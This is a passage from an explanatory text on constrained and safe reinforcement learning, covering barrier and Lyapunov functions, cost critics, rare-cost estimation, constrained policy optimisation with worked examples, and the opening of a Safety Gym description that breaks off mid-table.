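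The guarantee requires a correct model and strong enough controls. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m to stop, but a filter designed for 5 m/s² lets it keep its speed when it is 60 m away. Ames and colleagues point out that the permitted controls steer the system back towards the safe set if noise or modelling errors push it out. That doesn't help the car at 35 m, where no permitted control exists.

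The choice of h also matters. The distance to the obstacle is a poor barrier function because its rate of change is −v, and braking changes v only over time, so the condition on dh/dt places no immediate demand on the brakes. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) gives a general construction for such cases, but warns that it may fail when the controls have limits, as brakes do, and leaves that design problem open. The formula for the car avoids the problem because elementary physics gives the stopping distance, but few robots have such a simple formula.

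Familiar driving rules can also serve as barrier functions. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (Molnar, Orosz and Ames, 2023) analyses three of them: minimum distance, time headway (the gap divided by the car's speed) and time to conflict. It derives charts of safe settings for existing cruise controllers and checks the results in simulation. If the obstacle is stationary, a two-second headway gives the car 40 m at 20 m/s, which is just enough to stop. At 30 m/s it gives 60 m, but the car needs 90 m.

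A designer who can't write h may still be able to learn it from a simpler measurement. The safety margin g(s) in the method of Rao and colleagues describes only the present state. For the car it could be the distance to the obstacle, a comfortable 35 m. From this margin the method learns a safety value, with the update target

(1 − γ) g(s) + γ min( g(s), V(s′) ),

where s′ is the next state. As γ approaches 1, the safety value becomes the smallest margin that will ever occur. If a simulation lets the car run on past the obstacle under full braking, it stops 5 m beyond, so the safety value is −5, the same as h. Rao and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the states from which some control can avoid failure for ever. The car at 35 m has already left it.

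### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function was originally a kind of energy. If engineers can show that it keeps falling, the system must settle down. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to cost limits. Their function L gives each state an allowance for the cost still to come. It is never negative, it is zero once the episode ends, and at the start state it is no larger than the limit d. In every other state, a known feasible policy, the baseline, must satisfy

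c(s) + E[ L(s′) ] ≤ L(s).

Any other policy that passes this test in every state is also feasible. L at the first state is at least the first cost plus the expected L at the second state, which is at least the second cost plus the expected L at the third, and so on to the end. L at the first state is therefore at least the expected total cost, and d is at least as large as L there. This lets an algorithm replace the limit on a whole trajectory with a local test that it can apply to each state during training.

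The baseline's cost value passes the test exactly, but allows no improvement that takes extra risk. Chow and colleagues therefore add the unused part of the limit to it. Suppose a cautious driving policy has a collision on 1 trip in 100, the limit is 5 in 100, and a trip lasts 100 steps on average. Spreading the unused 0.04 evenly gives 0.0004 a step. In each state, the new policy may then choose actions for which the expected L of the next state is up to 0.0004 higher than under the baseline.

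Chow and colleagues criticise earlier Lyapunov methods in reinforcement learning because people had to craft the functions by hand, without principled guidelines. Their method computes the extra allowance by linear programming, so the designer supplies a feasible baseline policy instead of a formula for the Lyapunov function L. A feasible baseline may be hard to find. The set of policies the method searches is guaranteed to include an optimal one only if the baseline is close enough to optimal, and this is hard to check without knowing the optimum. In large problems a neural network has to approximate L, and the safety guarantee then depends on how accurately it does so.

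The 2018 algorithms choose actions by comparing values, which is awkward when an action is a continuous quantity such as brake pressure. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) addresses this case with two methods, which Kushwaha and Biron (2025) describe in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*. One corrects the policy's parameters to satisfy the constraint set by L, and the other corrects each action. The tests included simulated robots and real indoor navigation.

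Kushwaha and Biron also list the main open problems. A learned Lyapunov function may stop being valid when the network makes errors or the conditions change. A barrier filter may find no feasible action, or may leave the system in deadlock. For example, a car that stops behind a parked lorry and never moves again is deadlocked but still meets its safety condition.

### Estimating reward and cost from experience

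Without a formula or a model, the learner has to estimate V_C from observed outcomes. This estimate is called a critic, and a constrained algorithm can use the same methods to train one critic for reward and another for cost.

The simplest method averages the observed total costs. If 20 trips pass through the state with the obstacle 50 m ahead and 3 of them end in a collision, the estimate of V_C is 0.15. This method needs no assumptions about how the car moves, but it can update the estimate only after a trip ends. The estimate is also noisy, with a standard error of about 0.08 here.

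Bootstrapping uses the critic's own estimate for the next state. After each step, the learner moves V_C(s) part of the way towards the target

c + γV_C(s′).

If the next state has an estimate of 0.4, the step cost is 0 and γ is 0.99, then the target is 0.396. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises from 0.15 to about 0.175. The learner can make this update before the trip ends, and the update draws on other trips that passed through s′. But any error in V_C(s′) enters the new estimate, and earlier states can be slow to reflect a later cost. Suppose all estimates start at zero, the car takes ten steps a second, and the learner makes one update per step in the order the steps occur. The first crash from 35 m then raises only the value of the last state before impact. The second crash also raises the value of the state before that. The value of the starting state stays at zero until the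 twenty-sixth crash.

Generalised advantage estimation, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, lets the designer choose a point between these two methods. For cost, it starts from the one-step error

δ_t = c_t + γV_C(s_{t+1}) − V_C(s_t)

and adds up the later errors with shrinking weights:

A_C = δ_t + (γκ)δ_{t+1} + (γκ)²δ_{t+2} + …

This parameter is usually written λ, but we use κ because λ already stands for the Lagrange multiplier here. With κ = 0, the sum includes only the one-step error. With κ = 1, the sum equals the observed cost return minus the critic's estimate. Replacing c with the reward r and V_C with V gives the reward advantage.

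The table applies both versions to the last three steps of a trip that ends in a collision, with γ = 1:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward critic | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Reward advantage, κ = 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward advantage, κ = 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Reward advantage, κ = 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cost critic | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cost advantage, κ = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
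| Cost advantage, κ = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cost advantage, κ = 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The action at step 1 has a cost advantage of 0.1 or 0.9, depending on κ. A low κ relies on the critic, which may be wrong, while a high κ relies on the outcome of a single trip, which may be bad luck.

At 41 m and 20 m/s, the car can still just stop, but if it coasts for a tenth of a second, it is at 39 m and can't. Measured against the values for full braking, coasting therefore has a cost advantage of 1. An accurate critic would identify it as the fatal action at once, although the impact is more than three seconds away.

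### When the cost is rare

Suppose a driving policy has a collision in one episode out of 1,000, and the learner collects episodes in batches of 100. The probability that a batch contains no collision is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent, so most batches give an estimated collision rate of zero. A batch with one collision gives an estimate of 1 in 100, which is ten times too high. The estimates are right on average, but no single batch gives an estimate close to the true rate.

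If a policy averages one collision in 1,000 episodes, it takes about 3,000 episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one, and about 100,000 to estimate the rate with a relative standard error of 10 per cent. This noise also affects the Lagrange multiplier. With a limit of one collision in 2,000 episodes, the policy is infeasible, yet nine batches out of ten would lower the multiplier because they contain no collisions.

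Bootstrapping can spread information about a collision to earlier states, but it can't create that information. If the training data contain no collisions, a learned cost function can fit them perfectly by predicting zero everywhere. Raising the multiplier then doesn't help, because multiplying it by a predicted cost of zero gives zero.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trains agents partly on trajectories generated by a learned model, so errors in the predicted costs directly affect what the agents learn. The paper compares predicted and real costs over the first million interactions on simulated robots. On two versions of an ant-like robot, the real cost stays at zero for a long opening phase, and on one of them it first appears after about 400,000 interactions. The model correctly predicts no cost during this phase and picks up the cost when it appears.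 This is encouraging, but the cost here depends on speed and varies continuously. The paper also tests a cost that is rare and irreversible, casualties in a battle game, but does not report how many of these the model predicts.

A learner can make more use of the few collisions in its memory by sampling them more often than they occurred. This works best for learning a one-step cost that depends only on the state and action. If the same action in the same state causes a collision only sometimes, picking samples by their cost exaggerates the risk, unless the learner gives those samples less weight. Designers can also make the cost signal less sparse. For example, the cost shaping of Achiam and colleagues adds a predicted risk to the observed cost.

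### Critics that underestimate cost

Even with plenty of data, a cost critic can have a systematic error. Suppose two actions each have a true cost value of 0.2, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 0.1 three times out of four and 0.3 otherwise, so it averages 0.15. An agent that picks the action with the lower estimate therefore underestimates its cost on average, although neither estimate is biased. Bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier states.

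*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* argues that constrained training underestimates cost because a policy over its cost limit moves towards actions with low estimated cost. Reward critics, by contrast, commonly overestimate reward because agents favour actions with high estimated reward. Both errors make dangerous, high-reward actions look better than they are.

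The paper tests two established methods: Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimisation, and a Lagrangian method whose multiplier also responds to the history and trend of violations. It compares the critics' estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The critics in both methods consistently underestimated cost by a significant amount across several environments. An average over 1,000 episodes is a reasonable check for frequent costs, but if collisions occur at a rate of 1 in 1,000 episodes, 37 per cent of such samples would contain none.

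The proposed remedy keeps a memory of recent states in which a cost occurred. When the agent comes near one of them, the method adds an intrinsic cost c_I to the bootstrapped target, which becomes c + βc_I + γQ_C(s′, a′), and it adjusts β to keep the correction from overshooting. On eight simulated tasks with a limit of 25, this reduced violations during training while rewards stayed comparable to those of other methods. Adding a constant to every estimate did not work as well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so the gain apparently comes from raising the estimates in the right states. However, the memory starts empty, so the method adds no intrinsic cost until the first cost has occurred.

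### One combined critic or two separate ones

A designer could train one critic on the combined reward r − λc instead of training a separate cost critic. For a fixed policy and a fixed λ, nothing is lost, because the combined value is exactly V − λV_C. But when λ changes, the single critic has to relearn the value of every state. In a state with a reward value of 50 and a cost value of 2, the combined value is 48 at λ = 1 and 40 at λ = 5. The 40 cannot be calculated from the 48 alone, since 48 could also come from a reward value of 49 and a cost value of 1. With separate reward and cost critics, the algorithm only has to recombine their values using the new λ.

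Separate critics still need some relearning when the weight on cost changes, because a new weight leads to a new policy and both values depend on the policy. They also require training two networks, which is wasteful if the designer never intends to change the weight. Rao and colleagues instead use a safety critic that learns the safety value of the current policy and a second critic that learns a task value capped by the safety value. The safety critic learns faster so that the cap keeps up with the policy.

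*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) compares a combined critic with a partly separate one. SafeDQN, the combined critic, trains a single network on r − λc. SafeDSR, the partly separate one, learns successor features, which are the expected discounted sum of the features of future states and actions. One set of weights turns these features into a reward value Q, and another turns them into a cost value K. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q − λK, so λ is applied only when the agent chooses an action and isn't built into the learned values. Two entirely separate critics would each have to learn how the environment behaves, whereas SafeDSR learns this once for both values.

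The test environment is a flat maze with one, two or three rooms. The agent moves in four directions with slightly random step lengths. It receives 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 a step, and each step inside a marked area costs 1. The limit is 5, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and each method trains for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds. Girstl and colleagues count the training episodes that reach the goal with a cost of at most 5. The figures below are averages over the middle half of the runs:

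| | SafeDQN | SafeDSR |
|---|---|---|
| Safe goals, one room | 8,164 | 3,792 |
| Safe goals, two rooms | 98 | 2,138 |
| Safe goals, three rooms | 0.2 | 682 |
| Final episode cost, one room | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Final episode cost, two rooms | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Final episode cost, three rooms | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Final episode reward, three rooms | −10.0 | −2.7 |

The combined critic does clearly better in one room but much worse in the larger mazes. In three rooms its typical final reward is −10, the score for going 1,000 steps without reaching the goal. SafeDSR reaches the goal there more often, but its final cost of 5.8 is above the limit. Its plain mean cost over all ten runs is 26, because a few runs had very high costs.

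Girstl and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the form of the value function, but the two methods differ in other ways. SafeDSR makes ten updates at each training step, a setting SafeDQN lacks, and uses larger batches and a larger memory. It also oversamples rare costs in a tenth of each batch for the reward and cost predictors, and rare rewards in another tenth. The researchers tuned SafeDSR for this work but adapted existing settings for SafeDQN. They note that SafeDQN does much better in two rooms if it trains for longer, which is consistent with a combined critic relearning slowly but doesn't prove it. A direct test would give a combined critic and two complete critics the same data, updates and tuning.

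SafeDSR has a second advantage when the cost function changes. Girstl and colleagues trained it to avoid a diamond-shaped area, then moved the costs elsewhere. Retraining only the reward and cost weights shifted the agent's paths towards the new safe area, although the policy had never trained on the new costs. Results were generally better when the network that computes the features had first trained on observations from random walks through the whole maze. Without those observations, the agent had little experience of the area it had learned to avoid, and the new safe route could cross that area.

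## Constrained Policy Optimization on simulated robots, 2017

A critic estimates a policy's cost from data the policy has already produced. But to improve a robot's policy, an algorithm has to choose a new one before the robot has tried it, and the new policy should also stay within the cost limit. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to do this. They presented it as the first general-purpose algorithm to guarantee that every policy during training nearly satisfies the constraints, and they tested it on simulated robots with neural-network policies.

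### Predicting the cost of a policy before running it

Suppose the current policy, π_k, has just produced a batch of trajectories, and the algorithm is considering a new policy π. By Kakade and Langford's identity, the exact change in cost return depends on the states that π would visit, but the batch contains only states that π_k visited. CPO uses those states instead:

predicted J_C(π) = J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

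In this average, the states s come from the old policy and the actions a come from the new one. A_C is the cost advantage under the old policy. The algorithm can compute the average without running π by multiplying the advantage of each recorded action by π(a|s) / π_k(a|s), so an action that the new policy would take twice as often counts double. The prediction for reward has the same form.

The prediction is reliable only if the two policies visit similar states. A driving policy that brakes a little later than the old one may get closer to obstacles than the old one did, and the batch contains no data about those distances. CPO therefore confines each update to a trust region. It takes this idea from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an unconstrained algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015.

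The trust region contains every policy whose average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π_k is at most δ. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero if they are identical. The experiments used δ = 0.01, which would let a policy that chooses evenly between two actions in every state shift to probabilities of about 57 and 43 per cent.

Because δ limits an average over visited states, the policy can change much more in states it seldom visits. If a state accounts for 1 per cent of visits and nothing changes elsewhere, the policy can switch from choosing evenly between two actions there to always taking one of them without leaving the trust region. A dangerous state may well be one that the policy rarely visits.

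### One update, step by step

Each update of CPO goes through these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of trajectories.
2. Estimate the current cost return, and use the reward and cost critics to estimate the two sets of advantages.
3. Look for the policy with the highest predicted reward return among those in the trust region whose predicted cost return is at most d.
4. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, take a recovery step that only reduces cost.
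5. Check the proposed step against the batch, and shorten it until it passes.

For a neural network, the search in the third step is too expensive to carry out exactly. CPO approximates it by treating the predicted returns as linear in the policy's parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the predicted reward and b the gradient of the predicted cost. (A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes with each parameter.) H is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. The approximate problem is to

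maximise gᵀx

subject to J_C(π_k) − d + bᵀx ≤ 0

and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

A policy for one of the robots, a four-legged "ant", has about 4,500 parameters, so x is a list of about 4,500 numbers. Instead of searching for all of them directly, CPO solves the dual problem, which has only two unknowns, λ and ν. They determine the step:

x = H⁻¹(g − νb) / λ

In this formula, ν is the weight on cost, which was written λ in the delivery problem. Here λ is the multiplier for the trust region, and a larger λ gives a shorter step.

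With a single cost, both numbers have explicit formulas. Write e = J_C(π_k) − d for the excess over the limit, and let q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b. If the cost limit affects the step, then

λ = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − e²/s) )

ν = (r + λe) / s

If the cost limit has no effect, ν is 0 and λ is √(q / 2δ). (These formulas keep the factor ½ in the trust region, as the paper's main text does. Its printed dual problem fits a trust region without the ½, which makes the steps shorter by a factor of √2.)

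The ant's matrix H has about 20 million entries, so inverting it takes a lot of computation. CPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector. Zhang, Vuong and Ross list this approximation as one of three sources of error in CPO in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), along with the limited sample and the linear and quadratic approximations.

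A backtracking line search catches some of these errors. It recalculates the predicted cost and the KL divergence for the proposed policy without the linear and quadratic approximations, and it shortens the step if either is too large. But it uses the same batch as the rest of the update, so it can't detect an unrepresentative batch. If the robot happened to have few accidents in those episodes, the proposed policy can pass the check and still exceed the cost limit.

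After such an error, the next update may start above the limit. Often some policy in the trust region still meets the limit, and the ordinary update finds it. If the excess is too large for one step (e²/s greater than 2δ), CPO ignores the reward and reduces the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows:

x = −√(2δ / s) H⁻¹b

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, criticise this recovery step because it can make learning slow.

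### A worked update

Suppose a policy has two parameters and H is the identity matrix, so both parameters change the policy equally and independently. With δ = 0.5, the trust region is a circle of radius 1 around the current policy. If the reward gradient is (1, 1) and the cost gradient is (1, 0), raising either parameter increases reward, but only the first affects cost.

Without a cost limit, the best step follows the reward gradient to the edge of the circle. This step is (0.71, 0.71), with a predicted reward gain of 1.41 and a predicted cost increase of 0.71.

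If the policy's cost return is exactly at the limit, the first parameter can't increase, so the best step is (0, 1). The formulas give the same step. With q = 2, r = s = 1 and e = 0, both λ and ν are 1, so the step is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). The predicted reward gain falls from 1.41 to 1, and the predicted cost doesn't change.

The step also depends on how far the policy starts from the limit:

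| Cost return before the update | Step | Predicted reward gain | Predicted change in cost | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below the limit | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | +0.71 | 0 |
| 0.5 below | (0.5, 0.87) | 1.37 | +0.5 | 0.42 |
| At the limit | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 above | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.75 |
| 1.2 above | (−1, 0), recovery | −1 | −1 | – |

CPO recalculates ν at each update, so the weight on cost can go from 0 to 1.75 in a single update if the policy's position requires it. The van's multiplier could only reach that value in small steps.

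CPO's update can remain feasible when the current policy violates the constraint, although Yang and colleagues write that it becomes infeasible. In the fourth row, the policy is 0.6 above the limit, yet the update brings the predicted cost back to the limit and still gains a little reward. Only the last row needs recovery, because a step of length 1 cannot remove an excess of 1.2.

The first row shows a weakness. When a policy is well below the limit, the update doesn't account for cost and takes the full step towards higher reward. The policy can therefore approach the limit in full-sized steps, and whether it then stays within the limit depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

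### The worst-case bound

Achiam and colleagues prove that if the update solves the trust-region problem exactly, the new policy satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

To find ε_C, average the old policy's cost advantages over the new policy's actions in each state, and take the largest absolute value over all states. The rest of the last term depends only on the discount factor and the size of the trust region:

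| Discount factor γ | Multiple of ε_C, δ = 0.01 | Multiple of ε_C, δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.7 | 1.27 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 | 140 |
| 0.995 | 5,630 | 563 |

With a discount factor of 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the cost return can exceed the limit by up to 1,400 times ε_C under the bound. The robot experiments used a discount factor of 0.995, which makes this multiple about four times larger. Suppose that in one state the new policy moves one percentage point of probability from an action with a cost advantage of 0 to one with a cost advantage of 1. Then ε_C is at least 0.01, and with a discount factor of 0.995 and a limit of 10, the cost return could reach about 66 without violating the bound.

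If the cost is at most 1 per step and γ is 0.995, no policy can have a discounted cost return above 200. With a limit of 10, the bound reaches this maximum when ε_C is about 0.034, so it gives no new information at or above that value. Shrinking the trust region tightens the bound slowly, because the allowance is proportional to the square root of δ. If ε_C stayed the same, reducing the allowance from 5,630 times ε_C to ε_C would require a δ of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

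In practice ε_C also falls as the two policies become more alike, so smaller updates help somewhat more than the square root suggests. But the algorithm controls only the average divergence, while ε_C depends on the worst state. As the even-choice example showed, the policy can change completely in a rarely visited state and still stay within the trust region. The practical algorithm also uses samples and approximations, which the proof doesn't cover.

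Achiam and colleagues derived a stricter update that would keep every policy feasible if the first one was. It adds a safety margin to the predicted cost, and the margin grows with the square root of the KL divergence. They didn't use it because the steps would be too small. For example, with γ = 0.995 and ε_C fixed at 0.01, a policy 1 unit below the limit could move by a KL divergence of only about 0.000003 if its predicted cost stayed the same. That is about 1/3,000 of δ. CPO replaces this margin with the trust region, so the case for its safety depends mostly on experiments.

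### The Circle and Gather tasks

In Circle, one of the two tasks used in the experiments, the robot earns more reward the faster it runs around a large circle and the closer it stays to that circle. The safe area is a strip through the middle. With x as the robot's horizontal coordinate, the cost is 1 at every step where |x| exceeds a fixed value and 0 otherwise. The ant's target circle has a radius of 10, but its safe strip extends only 3 to either side of the centre. No wall stops the robot, so the cost is its only indication of where the strip ends. The best safe path runs up one edge of the strip and down the other.

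In Gather, the robot receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. Each episode has eight bombs, and there are two apples for the simplest robot and eight for the ant. The ant also loses 10 reward if it falls over, which ends the episode.

Achiam and colleagues trained three robots: a point mass with two controls, the ant with eight and a simple humanoid with ten. They ran every combination except the humanoid in Gather:

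| Task | Limit | Steps per episode | Steps per batch | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |

The Point-Gather limit allows about one bomb in every ten episodes. The designers chose these limits and wrote both cost functions by hand. They also trained policies with TRPO on the rewards alone, and those policies exceeded the limits.

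CPO approximately enforced the limit in all five environments. With the point mass, the cost return followed the limit almost exactly. The batch sizes help explain this. When the cost return is at the limit, a batch in Point-Gather contains over 3,000 episodes and about 330 bombs, enough to estimate the average cost to within about 5 per cent. A batch in Ant-Gather contains about 200 full-length episodes and 40 bombs, which gives a standard error of about 16 per cent if bombs are independent of one another. Bombs in both environments are far more common than a collision that happens once in 1,000 episodes.

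The choice of advantage estimate also affected safety. For the ant and the humanoid, using the full observed cost return (κ = 1 in the notation of the braking example) greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues tried κ values of 0.5, 0.92 and 1 for the cost advantages and chose 0.5, though 0.92 worked nearly as well. They used 0.95 for the reward advantages throughout.

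### Comparison with a gradually adjusted multiplier

Achiam and colleagues mainly compared CPO with primal-dual optimisation (PDO), which carries a multiplier from one update to the next, raising it when the cost return is above its limit and lowering it when the cost return is below. To make the comparison fair, they gave PDO the same trust region, line search and other settings as CPO.

PDO usually ended with a policy that met the limit, but it often exceeded the limit during training. In Ant-Circle, its costs stayed close to the limit until the ant learned to run, at around the 350th update, and then rose sharply. The multiplier had a step size of 0.01, so a cost return 10 above the limit raised it by only 0.1 per update. A robot that suddenly discovers a fast, high-cost way to move can therefore stay over the limit for many updates before the multiplier is large enough to bring its costs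 down. CPO generally kept closer to the limit without losing reward.

In the point-mass tasks, the researchers also started PDO's multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0. This kept the policy within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward. However, 1,000 is an extreme starting value. In Point-Circle, the cost return can be at most 5 below the limit, so the multiplier can fall by at most 0.05 per update and would still be at least 950 after 1,000 updates. It falls even more slowly in Point-Gather. The test shows that PDO can be sensitive to the multiplier's starting value, but it doesn't show how PDO would perform with a moderate value.

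The researchers tried only two step sizes for the multiplier, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported the better one. A more careful search might have narrowed the gap. CPO has the advantage of not needing this search, because it doesn't carry a multiplier over from one update to the next.

### Cost shaping with a danger predictor

To leave room for errors, Achiam and colleagues trained the robots on a stricter cost than the one they cared about. They call this cost shaping:

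C⁺ = C + Δ

Here C is the original cost and Δ is never negative. In the experiments, Δ was the predicted probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, which was 5 in Point-Circle and 20 for the ant and the humanoid. A small neural network predicted this probability, and the researchers retrained it after each batch. They did not add Δ to the cost in Point-Gather because its episodes are short.

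Shaping turns an abrupt cost into a gradual one. In Circle, the original cost is 0 up to the edge of the strip. With shaping, a robot running towards the edge starts to incur cost several steps before reaching it, so the learner can connect the cost with the robot's recent actions.

Because Δ is never negative, the shaped cost return is never below the original one. Any policy whose true shaped cost return is within the limit therefore satisfies the original constraint, even if the danger predictor is badly wrong. A predictor that overestimates danger makes the robot too cautious, and one that always predicts zero removes only the extra margin.

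If the predictor is certain of a violation for the 20 steps before it happens, Δ at full weight adds about 20 to the shaped cost over those steps, twice the limit in Ant-Circle. In Ant-Gather, where the limit is only 0.2, the researchers reduced the weight to 0.01, so the same prediction adds about 0.2.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* compares CPO with and without shaping on the original cost. Shaping generally brought the robots closer to the true limit and almost completely compensated for the algorithm's approximation errors. Even without shaping, CPO nearly satisfied the constraint. The main learning curves need careful reading because, except in Point-Gather, they show the shaped cost, which the algorithm constrained, rather than the original cost.

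### Fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50

Achiam and colleagues also trained robots with TRPO on a single combined signal, the reward minus a fixed penalty times the shaped cost. They tried penalties of 1, 5 and 50. The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, but adding a positive penalty to the reward would encourage violations.

In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 produced policies that maximised reward but incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, the policies minimised cost but never learned to earn any reward. CPO reached a compromise between reward and cost without a manually chosen penalty.

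The result resembles the van's switch from always fast to always slow at a penalty of 4, but the cause must be partly different. An ant that loops inside the safe strip can earn reward without incurring the original cost, so standing still is not the best policy even under a heavy penalty. The penalty probably discouraged the ant from moving before it had learned to run well. Under CPO, ν is zero while the cost return is far below the limit, so the robot can learn to run first and is penalised for cost only when its cost return nears the limit.

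The researchers tested no fixed penalty between 1 and 5, so this experiment doesn't show that every fixed penalty fails. Yang and colleagues later reran the point-mass tasks and found that a fixed penalty nearly satisfied the constraint and earned slightly more reward than PDO, but only after considerable effort to find a good value.

### Later changes to the update

Later algorithms also use reward advantages, cost advantages and the gap between the cost return and the limit, but they differ in how they compute the policy update from these quantities.

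PCPO, an algorithm by Yang and colleagues, first takes the best step for reward within the trust region and then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost meets the limit. In the worked example at the limit, it would step to (0.71, 0.71) and then move back to (0, 0.71), for a reward gain of 0.71, compared with 1 for CPO. PCPO does better after a violation. With an excess of 1.2, it would go to (−1.2, 0.71), which brings the predicted cost back to the limit in one update, whereas CPO's recovery step leaves it 0.2 above. But this step is longer than the trust region allows, and PCPO's worst-case bound grows with the size of the violation.

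On the two point-mass tasks, Yang and colleagues reported that PCPO had 66 and 15 times less constraint violation than CPO for the same improvement in reward. Zhang and colleagues object that PCPO does not consistently outperform CPO. The 2026 comparison by Belouadah and colleagues supports this objection on one simulated ant, where PCPO's reward was 1,729 and CPO's was 3,056 at a similar cost.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the matrix H. Their algorithm, FOCOPS, first works out the best new action probabilities in each state, as if the policy could take any form:

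new probability ∝ old probability × exp( (A − νA_C) / λ )

FOCOPS then trains the neural network towards these probabilities with ordinary gradient steps. For example, a policy might choose with equal probability between a risky action, whose reward and cost advantages are both +0.5, and a cautious one, whose advantages are both −0.5. With λ = 1, the probability of the risky action becomes 73 per cent if ν is 0, stays at 50 per cent if ν is 1 and falls to 27 per cent if ν is 2. In practice, FOCOPS keeps λ fixed and adjusts ν gradually, instead of calculating ν afresh at each update as CPO does.

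In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) address the weakness in the first row of the table. They observe that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it, because its cost estimates are noisy and the constraint affects the update only near the limit. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, adds a term to the trust region that makes steps towards higher cost count as longer when the policy is close to the limit. A parameter β sets the strength of this term, and as β approaches zero the update becomes CPO's.

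In the worked example with 0.5 units of room, CPO uses all of it, with a step of (0.5, 0.87). With β = 1 and the function that Milosevic and colleagues used in their experiments, C-TRPO would propose about (0.29, 0.87) before its line search. The predicted reward gain falls from 1.37 to 1.15, but the policy keeps more than 40 per cent of that room. If C-TRPO does cross the limit, it reduces cost until the cost return is down to 80 per cent of the limit, so that the next small error doesn't push it over again. In tests on eight tasks, it had fewer violations than CPO during training and earned competitive rewards. The researchers caution that it still depends on accurate cost estimates.

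Later methods still use CPO's trust region and sampled predictions. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) builds its ACPO algorithm on similar trust-region updates, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), like CPO, bases its predictions on the current policy's samples. Other researchers prefer simpler updates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CPO as more mathematically structured but harder to implement than PPO-Lagrangian, a popular method that gradually adjusts a multiplier.

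CSPO, the 2026 algorithm of Belouadah and colleagues, adjusts a multiplier gradually and adds an immediate correction whenever the policy exceeds the limit. The correction is meant to return the policy to the limit quickly without overshooting. It depends on how steeply cost changes with the policy's parameters. For the same excess, a cost gradient three times as large needs a step only a third as long, because each unit of movement removes three times as much cost. Like CPO, CSPO needs a good estimate of the cost gradient, which Belouadah and colleagues warn can become noisy when costs are sparse or change abruptly.

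## Safety Gym, 2019: hand-written costs and limits

Every algorithm in the previous section requires a cost function and a limit that someone has already chosen. The algorithms were hard to compare because researchers used different tasks and evaluation methods. *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced a common test called Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks with built-in costs. Ray, Achiam and Amodei all worked at OpenAI, and Achiam was also the first author of the 2017 paper on CPO.

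### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must first learn to walk.

Each robot can attempt three tasks. In Goal it moves to a marked area, in Button it presses whichever button is highlighted, and in Push it moves a box to a marked area. A new target appears after each success. The robot earns a reward for each success and smaller rewards for making progress towards one.

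The robot may encounter five kinds of object along the way:

| Object | Description | What the robot should not do |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor that offers no resistance | Enter it |
| Vase | A small movable block that represents something fragile | Touch or move it |
| Pillar | A rigid, fixed obstacle | Touch it |
| Button | One of several buttons in the Button task | Press one that isn't the current target |
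| Gremlin | A moving object | Touch it |

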